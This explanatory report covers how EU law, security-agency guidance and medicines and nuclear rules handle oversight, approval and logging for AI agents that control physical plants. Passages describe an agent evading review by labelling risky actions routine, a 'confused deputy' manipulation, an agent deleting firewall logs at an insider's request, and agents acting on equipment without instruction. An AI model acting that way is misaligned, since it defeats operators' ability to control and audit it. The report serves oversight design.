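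The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a narrow gateway to high-risk classification, because infrastructure AI must meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they predate the omnibus's final wording. A listed system can still avoid high-risk classification if its provider concludes, under conditions set out in Article 6, that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document this assessment, and authorities can ask to see it.

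### Logs, instructions and oversight

The omnibus did not amend Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 or 26, which contain the main duties on logs, instructions and oversight. These articles divide the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A utility that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use. The article does not specify which events to record for infrastructure, so a provider could decide not to log an action that the agent proposed and an operator refused.

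Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for physical infrastructure, because repeated pressure surges can weaken a pipe that does not burst until the following year.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but Article 13 does not require a reason for each action. A provider that builds its agent on another company's model will need that company's help to meet some of these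 requirements, and the act requires the two to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access.

Article 14 concerns human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
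- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and tell workers before using it in their workplace.

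### Does the AI Act require anyone to see a plan first?

No article of the AI Act expressly requires an infrastructure agent to show a plan before carrying it out. A provider could try to satisfy Article 14 with a monitoring screen, an override and a stop button. The article also refers to reversing an output, which implies that the output may already have had an effect. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the act generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, so the lack of a similar check for pumps and valves looks deliberate.

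There is still a good argument that Article 14 sometimes requires advance review. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the overseer must be able to disregard the system's output. If an agent discharges a tank of chemicals into a river, nobody can disregard or reverse that afterwards. The overseer can stop such actions only before the agent takes them, so the provider should need either an approval gate or a limit that prevents the agent from taking them at all. This is an inference from the text, and no court can have tested it against an infrastructure operator, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

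Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them, based on a high-risk system, that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, so a family whose water goes off cannot use it. This exclusion matters less than it appears to, because few pump commands are decisions about a particular person and the explanation would come too late to stop anything. It is still odd that the two laws together require a pallet truck that learns its routes to communicate why it is turning left, but do not require an agent that controls a town's water to communicate why it is closing a valve.

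### New dates and a new division of labour

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its duties on planned actions and records |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure |
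| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components of other regulated products, such as pressure equipment; deadline for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under a recital to the omnibus, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the duties began. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell early and to describe later changes as minor. Replacing the agent's language model ought to count as a significant change, for the same reasons it ought to count as a change in an American chemical plant.

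The omnibus also changed how the two laws fit together. Previously, both could have applied to a vision system that detects humans near a machine, an example given in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. The omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where the act applies only in a few respects. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation for high-risk AI that is a safety component of machinery or is itself machinery. These must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on logging, instructions, human oversight, log retention and incident reporting.

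The list of articles to be reflected does not include Article 26. A company that uses an AI-controlled machine will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a trained overseer or keep the logs, unless the machine's AI is also high-risk because of its use. National governments may impose these duties themselves, since the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect workers who use machinery.

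### Unfinished standards

Manufacturers usually demonstrate compliance by following harmonised standards, technical documents that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. *Why does presumption of conformity matter* (2026), by the testing company Intertek, reported in August that the EU had not yet published the first list of harmonised standards for the Machinery Regulation.

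Trade associations had already asked the Commission, in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), to postpone the rules on software corruption and the five-year log, arguing that the relevant standards would come too late for manufacturers to use. The omnibus did not postpone these rules. IBF Solutions reports that EN 50742, which addresses protection against corruption, has reached its final draft.

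Two standards on AI logging were still unfinished in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that describes common logging capabilities and an information model for events, had reached its final draft. EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to support the AI Act, had reached the public enquiry stage.

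According to the German standards and testing body VDE, the draft of EN 18229-1 distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as a new user. The draft also has providers use risk management to identify which events to log. This is sensible because a water network and a recruitment tool need different logs, but the finished standard may therefore not settle whether an agent must log its refused proposals.

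Human oversight seems to be further behind. Judging by its title, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition of the draft, covers only logging in this part. Providers will have to work out from Article 14 how much warning an overseer needs and when to delay an action.

### A warehouse robot and a water-network agent

Suppose a warehouse buys a newly designed self-driving pallet truck in March 2027, and the truck learns better routes from its own trips. This makes it at least partially self-evolving. Before it reverses out of aisle 4 and turns left, it must communicate this move and the reason for it to its operators. An arrow projected on the floor and the words "aisle 5 blocked" on its screen would probably be enough. A passing visitor is not an operator but also benefits from the arrow. Nobody has to approve the turn, provided the truck can make it without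 creating a hazardous situation.

If the software in the cameras that detect people keeps learning, a notified body must assess it, and the data behind its safety decisions must remain available for a year. If the supplier has frozen the software, the Machinery Regulation probably treats the cameras as ordinary devices for detecting people. The manufacturer may then certify them without a notified body, but only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In either case, the warehouse has none of the AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems. It must still take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, because that duty also covers AI that is not high-risk, such as the truck's route-learning software.

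Suppose a town's water utility buys an agent in January 2028 that sets pump speeds and closes valves to isolate burst pipes. Isolating bursts protects the network, so the agent is very likely a safety component and therefore high-risk under the AI Act. Its provider must build in logging and a way to intervene, and the utility must assign a trained person to oversee it. If the flow in one main jumps at 02:10 and the agent decides to close a valve, the Act does not expressly require it to get that person's approval first.

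The utility should probably delay some valve closures anyway, because closing a valve too fast can cause a pressure surge that breaks a pipe, and an override cannot repair the pipe. The utility could let the agent make slow closures on its own but require approval for any closure that would cut off a hospital. It could also keep the logs for several years instead of six months and include proposals that staff refused. If a malfunction seriously and irreversibly disrupts the supply, the provider must report it no later than two days after becoming aware of it.

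If the utility had bought the same agent in November 2027, these duties would apply only once the supplier significantly changed the agent's design, or from August 2030 if the agent was intended for public authorities.

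## Guidance from national cyber security agencies

European law leaves the water utility to decide how to connect its agent to the pumps and which events to log. Cyber security agencies have published more practical advice in two joint documents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published the first, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. Six of the nine, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, published the second, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026.

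Neither document is binding. CISA and its partners state that theirs does not impose requirements or override legal duties, so a chemical plant that follows it still needs its management of change procedure. The second document includes a disclaimer of liability for any reliance on it.

### How much an agent may control

CISA and its partners sort a plant's systems into layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom and the business network at the top. They expect conventional predictive models in the lower layers and language models mostly in the business layers, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. The agent in the pump example sends commands from a much lower layer.

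The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can fabricate plausible answers. The agencies do not define a safety decision. For example, cutting the feed to a worn pump may seem to be a production decision, but it also affects safety if a sudden loss of feed would overheat the reactor.

When an AI system only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the plant's existing change management process. This suits a proposal to clean the pumps' shared filter every month, but not an urgent pump changeover.

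The advice is to "limit" AI's direct control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where the AI updates the control logic, the plant should use safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to call in a person. For example, an agent might make small adjustments to a reactor's feed rate unattended until the reactor reached 65 °C or two thermometers gave different readings, so that a person would review only these exceptions.

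The agencies also want operators to be able to manage without the AI. They advise plants to set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control, and to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. For example, an operator who goes to listen to pump A gets information that the agent did not select.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a system

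CISA uses "explainability" to mean making the reasoning behind an individual AI decision understandable to users, and "transparency" to mean making the development and operation of the whole system open and accessible. The "Reason" row of a plan record falls under explainability, while the model version and the list of the agent's permissions fall under transparency. A reviewer most needs to see the exact commands that the agent is about to send, which neither term obviously covers.

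The agencies advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output, and to explore tools that make its decisions easier to understand. They call such insight critical for safety and regulatory compliance. However, they acknowledge that these tools are meant to help AI developers understand their models, and that it is an open question whether the tools would be adequate for operational technology.

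The reviewer should therefore be able to reject the pump plan based on its commands, readings and predicted effect, even if the stated reason is persuasive.

### Which actions need a person's approval

The second document is mainly about office IT. Its examples involve procurement, customer support and software patches, and it refers readers to the first document for AI governance in operational technology. But it also addresses critical infrastructure operators, and its advice on approval is more detailed.

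The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say that agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that operators should add checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A chemical plant would have to draw up its own list, and the agencies suggest basing it on each action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

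The agencies say agents should only have low-risk tasks, but they also call for approval of high-impact actions, probably because a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk step. They separately ask designers to prevent agents from moving into riskier activities on their own.

System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid review by classifying an action such as a pump changeover as routine. The classification therefore has to be defined in software that the agent cannot edit.

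For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies would accept approval by several AI agents. High-stakes actions would also need a person's approval. The rule for moderate stakes is the weakest part of the scheme, at least for a plant. If three agents use the same model and none has a reading for the filter, their agreement that pump A is worn is little better evidence than one agent's conclusion. A conventional validator or a digital twin would provide a more independent check.

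The agencies also recommend checking an agent's permission at every action, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that the system made at start-up and never revisited. A similar problem arises without an attacker when someone approves an expired plan. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when needed and cryptographically signing authorised commands. A control system that checks the signature can reject a command altered after approval.

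### What the log should contain

CISA and its partners advise plants to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components, and to identify the AI in the logs separately from ordinary users and machines. If an agent starts a pump through an operator's account, the log will show that the operator started it. Investigators need to be able to tell whether the operator started the pump or the agent started it with the operator's approval.

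The second document calls for logging much more: prompts, tool calls, uses of memory, internal reasoning, decisions, actions, and changes to the agent's identity or privileges. Prompts matter because an agent's distinct identity does not show who was directing it. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone with few privileges manipulates an agent that has many, so a log without prompts would show only a trusted agent doing something it had permission to do.

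Logs also need protection from the agent itself. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. The surrounding software or the control system must therefore record the agent's actions.

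Neither document sets a retention period. According to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*, US federal agencies must keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. That rule does not apply to private plants.

### Logs too long to read

The agencies that ask for this information also warn that agent logs are hard to use. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make them very big, and much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight.

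Suppose an agent checks a plant every five minutes, and each check adds 10,000 words of instructions, procedures, readings and reasoning to the log. The log would grow by 2.88 million words a day, which would take 200 hours to read at 240 words a minute. If 9,000 of the 10,000 words never changed and the system stored them only once, a day's log would still take about 20 hours to read.

The agencies suggest storage-efficient logging, automated analysis alongside human review, and priority for cases where a guardrail triggered or a person refused an action. A plant could also keep short plan records in addition to the full log. Twelve 200-word records take ten minutes to read, and a reviewer can open the full log for any that look strange.

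Under this arrangement, reviewers would miss a leaking seal that the agent overlooks, because the agent would propose nothing and there would be no plan record to read. To catch such cases, they would also have to sample some of the other 276 checks. Reading five a day, without the repeated material, would take about 20 minutes.

Discarding the rest of the log would be risky, because investigators may be unable to recreate it. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. But keeping the full log also creates a security problem. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage, and an agent's full log might contain the plant's procedures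 and limits as well as its readings.

Zorz (2026) explains in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA's separate logging guidance for federal agencies, from August 2026, focuses on whether agencies can use their logs when they are attacked. A plant could test its own logs by picking a pump start from last month and timing how long an engineer takes to find out who proposed it, who approved it and on what readings.

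### Where the two documents pull apart

The guidance differs most on what an agent may control. The earlier advice to limit active control without a person involved implies that some is acceptable, whereas the later advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks. A chemical reactor is hazardous, but a plant's managers could argue that a small feed adjustment within approved limits is a low-risk task. That argument is reasonable for an agent with a short list of permitted actions, but not for one that can operate everything, because the agencies warn against giving agents broad access to critical systems.

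The documents also differ in how the AI connects to other systems. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no persistent access to the control network. The later document describes agents that call tools directly, with a central check on each request. An agent that can only receive data cannot start a pump, so an operator who wants the agent to act must build a controlled route for its commands.

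The documents also give different advice on handling failure. The later one recommends that an uncertain agent stop and escalate to a person. This works well for a half-finished purchase order, but an agent that stopped halfway through a pump changeover could leave both pumps running. CISA and its partners advise returning to ordinary automation, which is safer in this case. The agent can start a changeover sequence that the control system completes by itself.

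### The pump changeover under both documents

Neither document contains a design for an agent that acts on a plant, so the following is an inference from their separate recommendations:

1. The plant copies its readings over a one-way link to a database outside the control network, where the agent can read them.
2. The agent writes its plan record and leaves it in a staging area. It has no connection to the pumps.
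3. Software on the plant's side collects the record, confirms the agent's identity and looks up each action in a table that engineers have written. The table allows a 10% feed cut without approval but not a pump changeover.
4. A validator checks both actions against the current state of the plant. An operator sees the changeover next to live readings from the plant's own instruments, and approves or refuses it.
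5. The plant-side software signs the permitted commands, with an expiry time of 14:15, and sends them to the control system.
6. The ordinary controllers carry them out. If the agent fails, they keep running and the operators take over its work.
7. A separate store, which the agent cannot alter, logs the proposal, the readings, the decision and the resulting flow.

On a strict reading of the low-risk rule, the agent should not trigger the changeover even with approval. It would recommend the changeover and an operator would start pump B by hand. This adds very little work, since the operator has to read the plan anyway.

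The table of actions would probably take the most work, because engineers would have to classify every command available to the agent and attach conditions, such as a locked pump door, to many of them.

### Later work at NIST, and a complaint from industry

NIST, the US standards institute, has several relevant projects, but most are at an early stage. Its February 2026 initiative on agent standards includes research on agent security and identity, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a plan for guidance on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The guidance would help operators state their requirements to suppliers, and would address the need for explainability, fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Deterministic behaviour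 will be difficult to achieve with language models, since their developers usually build in some randomness. No draft of the guidance seems to have appeared by early December.

NIST also intended to cover AI in the next revision of its operational technology guide, as Executive Gov reported when the work began. A draft came out in September, but NIST did not mention AI in its summary of the main updates.

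The most concrete new advice is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is also voluntary. (Since a presidential order in September, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", as Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains.) The practices cover incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, including manipulating physical equipment without authorisation. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

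*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article in National Law Review, includes keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs among the recommended practices. Another is preserving rejected actions where an investigation needs them, which the AI Act does not expressly require. The article expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some legal weight even though they are voluntary.

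In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop's report. Participants had discussed incidents that could not be reproduced. NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and may revise its advice on logs, but MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST has set no deadlines.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the October practices for concentrating on AI laboratories and neglecting the organisations that their agents harm. The writer sells security services and so has a commercial interest, but the article gives sound advice on evidence, which is to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and rely on the log of the system that received the commands.

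## Audit trails and draft AI rules in medicines manufacturing

Medicines factories already depend on logs of this kind, because they decide whether to sell a batch largely based on its records. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a factory can test only a small sample of each batch. For the rest, it relies on records showing that it made them by a process it had already shown to work. In the European Union, an expert called a Qualified Person must certify each batch before sale. In the United States, the factory's quality unit must review the batch records before release.

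A medicines factory can hold a finished batch in a warehouse while someone examines what an agent did to it, and no patient is at risk in the meantime. A chemical reactor lacks this check, and even in a medicines factory it does not protect a worker beside a dryer full of solvent vapour. It may also come too late to save the batch.

### What an audit trail must hold

Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems. The current version dates from 2011, and the consultancy ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025) compares it with a proposed replacement. The draft comes from EU inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates, and appears in PIC/S's *Annex 11*. The American rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose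 main audit trail clause is in eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*.

| | Annex 11 (2011) | 21 CFR 11.10 | Draft Annex 11 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Identity of the operator | Not listed in the audit trail clause | User, and role if the user has several |
| What | Changes and deletions relevant to GMP | Entries and actions that create, modify or delete records; earlier information must stay visible | The change, with old and new values |
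| When | Date and time | Date and time | Date and time, recorded as the event happens |
| Why | The reason for a change or deletion | Not required | The system prompts the user for a reason |
| Switching off | Not addressed | Not addressed, beyond the word "secure" | Only an administrator outside production can do it, and doing it leaves an entry |
| Review | Regular | Available to the regulator | Before batch release, unless the factory can justify a later review |

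The 2011 text is less strict than the table suggests, because it only recommends that manufacturers consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. The draft makes the audit trail a standard function of any system that controls a process. It also calls for reviewers who took no part in the work and makes checking the reasons for changes a key part of their review.

Part 11 does not require audit trails to record reasons, but other US manufacturing rules partly fill this gap by requiring factories to record and justify any deviation from written production procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has enforced Part 11 selectively since 2003. In guidance on the rule's scope, the FDA acknowledged concerns that interpreting the rule broadly, including its audit trail requirements, would raise costs and discourage new technology.

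Part 11 also requires two controls that apply before an action takes place. The system must enforce the permitted order of steps, where appropriate, and check that only authorised individuals can perform an operation. Enforcing the order of steps could stop an agent from starting the tablet press while the granules are still in the dryer, whatever reason the agent gave.

Medicines manufacturers also keep audit trails for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Part 11 requires factories to keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes, and European factories must keep batch documents for at least five years after certification.

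The EU guide is written as guidance and uses "should" throughout. But for veterinary medicines, GMP requirements, including those on computerised systems and data integrity, became directly binding law on 16 July 2026, as Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains.

### An agent is not obviously a user

The draft Annex 11 calls for a log of all "manual user interactions" and a unique, personal account for every user. Part 11 similarly refers to operator entries and actions. If an agent changes a dryer's setpoint through a software connection, a supplier could argue that the change needs no entry because nobody made it manually.

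An inspector would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of an audit trail. But the wording also affects a preventive control. Under the draft, when a person enters critical values by hand, systems should check that they are plausible, for example within expected ranges. The draft does not expressly extend this check to values from an agent, which need it at least as much.

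A person prompted to type a reason may stop and reconsider, but a language model will produce a fluent sentence every time, and that sentence may not give the real reason.

### Which models the draft AI annex allows

In July 2025 the same inspectors proposed a new annex on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*. It applies to machine-learning models that a factory uses in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

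The draft covers only models that are deterministic and static (they do not keep learning during use). Under the draft, other models, including generative AI and large language models, should not be used in critical applications. Factories may use these other models for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

This exclusion does not quite follow from the two conditions, although the draft presents it as if it does. A language model is usually static between updates, and an engineer can switch off most of the deliberate randomness in its output. A model set up this way might come close to meeting both conditions, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

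Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft never uses the word "agent". An agent's status under the draft therefore depends on its parts. An agent that runs on a language model is excluded, while one that combines a frozen classifier with ordinary control rules could qualify.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

For the models the draft does allow, explanation takes the form of feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. The draft's two examples are LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

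Suppose a frozen model estimates the chance that a load of granules is still too wet to press into tablets. It uses the temperature of the air leaving the dryer, which stays low while water is evaporating, and the amount of water added earlier. The figures are invented.

| Readings | Predicted chance of being too wet |
|---|---|
| Both typical | 10% |
| Cool exhaust air only | 30% |
| Extra water only | 40% |
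| Cool exhaust air and extra water | 80% |

One load has both cool air and extra water, so the prediction is 70 percentage points above the typical one. Changing the air reading first adds 20 points (from 10 to 30), while changing it after the water reading adds 40 (from 40 to 80). The Shapley value for air is the average, 30 points. The same calculation for water gives 30 and 50, so its Shapley value is 40 points. The two values add up to the 70-point difference.

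An engineer would accept this because both readings are physically related to wet granules. If the model also received the dryer's serial number, and the serial number accounted for 50 of the points, the engineer should suspect that the model had merely learned which dryer usually runs wet. The draft makes this kind of review part of approving the test results.

However, the draft requires factories to record these features only during testing, not for decisions in daily use. The record serves as evidence for approving the model and does not give operators a reason before each action.

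Feature attribution is much less useful for an agent's plan, partly because the number of input combinations to compare grows so quickly. Two inputs give four combinations, but 20 give more than a million, and a language model may receive thousands of words. Software can estimate each input's share from a sample of combinations, so their number alone would not rule the method out.

The bigger difficulty is that a plan has no single score to divide among the inputs. In the plan for the two feed pumps, attribution might show that the vibration reading contributed most to the words "start pump B". It would not explain why the agent cut the feed before the changeover, or why it didn't send a fitter to look at pump A. Those choices depend on what the agent expected to happen and on the alternatives it rejected, and neither is an input. A reviewer would learn more from the predicted effect in the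 plan record, which can later be checked against what happened in the plant.

### Confidence scores and the "undecided" outcome

The draft also asks factories, where applicable, to log a model's confidence in each prediction during testing. The model should have a threshold, so that it makes predictions only when suitable. If its confidence is very low, the factory should consider having it return "undecided".

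Suppose the dryer model is tested on 1,000 loads. Its confidence is at least 95% for 900 of them, and 9 of those answers are wrong. Its confidence is lower for the other 100, and 21 of those answers are wrong. If the factory acts on every answer, it makes 30 errors. If it sets a threshold of 95% and sends the 100 loads below it to the laboratory, it makes 9. The factory can use the log to choose the threshold by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a laboratory test.

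A confidence threshold works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Drapeau objects that a language model can assign high probability to fluent text that is false. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a plan. If an agent is 95% likely to get each of ten steps right, and the errors are independent, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance of being right, but a threshold below 95% applied to each step would not trigger.

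### When people check every output

Under the draft, a factory may test a model less thoroughly if the model only informs a person's decision. A factory that does so must describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, this may mean checking every output from the model.

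Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a company that its author advised as a consultant. The company used an AI tool to classify the seriousness of production faults. Quality staff approved each classification, and each looked plausible. A later comparison showed that the tool always rated one site's faults medium or low, though some should have been high risk. The site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and scored an event low if it didn't find words such as "sterile".

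Following other parts of the draft might have exposed the error before anyone used the tool. The draft requires test data to include all relevant subgroups and mentions geographical sites as one way to define them. If the test set had included packaging faults, feature attribution could have shown how much the tool's output depended on the word "sterile". Otherwise, both the attribution and the individual approvals would have looked fine.

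American regulators have been blunter about human review. FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) was addressed to a small maker of homeopathic products that had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. The company had distributed products without validating its process, and explained that the agent had never mentioned that validation was required. If the company resumes production with AI assistance, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

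That is close to requiring approval for everything an agent proposes. The letter addresses one company and concerns documents, so it is weak authority on changes to a dryer's setpoints. But the FDA based the demand on existing manufacturing rules that apply to every drug maker, so it could presumably make the same demand elsewhere.

### The dispute over excluding language models

The public consultation on the drafts ran from July to October 2025. The AI annex drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). At a meeting in February, industry associations asked for the option to use language models even in critical applications, provided there is a robust framework for managing the risks. Regulators took no position at the time.

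A prominent objection, Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations*, was that guidance should not ban particular technologies outright. Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the intended use, its importance for quality, and the controls around it. Drapeau adds that the industry has long validated things that vary, such as biological assays, and manages human variability through training, procedures and personal accountability.

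There is also a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validation assumes that a system will keep behaving as it did when the factory tested it. Drapeau, who thinks regulators are willing to reconsider the exclusion, concedes that language models make this assumption less reliable because their output varies, users often cannot inspect the training data, and the supplier may change the model without notice. The draft also requires factories to show that their test cases were absent from the training data, which they cannot do if they have never seen that data.

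Determinism still seems a poor test for which models to allow, because the fault classifier would have been just as wrong if it had given identical answers every time. A rule based on the consequences of an error would be better targeted, although inspectors would find it harder to apply than a list of forbidden models.

EMA appears to be moving in that direction. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026) that the drafting group was considering whether to shift the focus from a model's type to its impact on quality and patients (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announcement include how far guardrails can prevent or contain fabricated data, and whether there are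 critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

The answers to that last question matter most for agents and may favour permission. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the presentations on all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, though the agency also invited academics and other regulators.

*New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, a summary of the inspectors' work plan, lists the final text of the AI annex as due at the European Commission by the end of 2026. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December, so its exclusion of language models remains a proposal. The revised Annex 11, which drew about 2,900 comments, is not on the list of texts due by the end of 2026, and factories still work under the 2011 version.

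### A longer drying time

Suppose a factory dries wet granules in hot air before pressing them into tablets. Its approved instructions set a drying time of 40 minutes, within a validated range of 35 to 45, and require a final moisture between 1.0% and 2.0%. Drying starts at 10:00. At 10:35 the moisture is 2.9% and falling by 0.08 percentage points a minute. At that rate it will be 2.1% after 45 minutes of drying, which is slightly too wet, and 1.7% after 50. An agent that runs on a language model proposes extending the drying time to 50 minutes.

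Under the draft AI annex, the factory should not be using this agent here, because drying time directly affects the product. The draft also covers models that inform a person's decision and makes no exception for language models, so it would be a weak defence to say that the agent only advises and a person decides. The factory could instead use a frozen classifier that returns "dry", "wet" or "undecided", with ordinary software that extends the drying time up to 45 minutes.

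Even if the final annex allows the agent to make proposals, an operator shouldn't approve this one alone. Fifty minutes is outside the validated range, so it is a deviation and the quality unit needs to be involved. American rules require the factory to justify and document a missed time limit, and allow it only if it does not compromise quality. The best evidence would be earlier trials in which the drug withstood, say, 60 minutes at the same temperature. The agent's moisture forecast is no substitute, because it does not predict whether the extra heat damages the drug.

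The quality unit has until 10:45 to decide. If nobody answers, the dryer should stop at 45 minutes and the factory should hold the load. Suppose a supervisor enters the new time at 10:41, after the quality unit agrees. An entry based on the draft Annex 11 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | A. Meyer, shift supervisor |
| What | Drying time for batch 2217 changed from 40 to 50 minutes |
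| When | 12 January 2027, 10:41 CET |
| Why | Moisture 2.9% at 35 minutes; predicted 2.1% at 45 minutes, above the 2.0% limit |

This entry would answer the draft's four questions without mentioning the agent. The factory should add the agent's identity and version, the quality unit's approval and a link to the original proposal. It should also store proposals that staff refuse. The draft would arguably require a record of a supervisor's click on "refuse", but it does not expressly require the factory to keep the refused proposal.

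Before release, a reviewer who took no part in the drying checks the entry against the dryer's temperature and moisture records, and the Qualified Person can see the result of that review. If the agent has proposed the same extension for thirty batches in a row, each entry may look reasonable by itself. But someone who compares all thirty could notice that the granules now reach the dryer wetter than they used to, and look for the fault upstream.

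## Nuclear power plants and their regulators

Customers use electricity the moment a nuclear power station generates it, so the station cannot hold it back for inspection as a factory can with medicines. Nuclear regulators therefore rely more on controlling who may act. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses individual reactor operators as well as plants, and one of its older rules, which does not mention AI, requires a licensed operator's consent before many individual actions.

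### Whose consent a change in power needs

Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) sets conditions for US power reactor licences. Paragraph (i) allows only licensed operators and senior operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, with exceptions such as supervised trainees. "Controls" means equipment, like control rods, that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or slow down.

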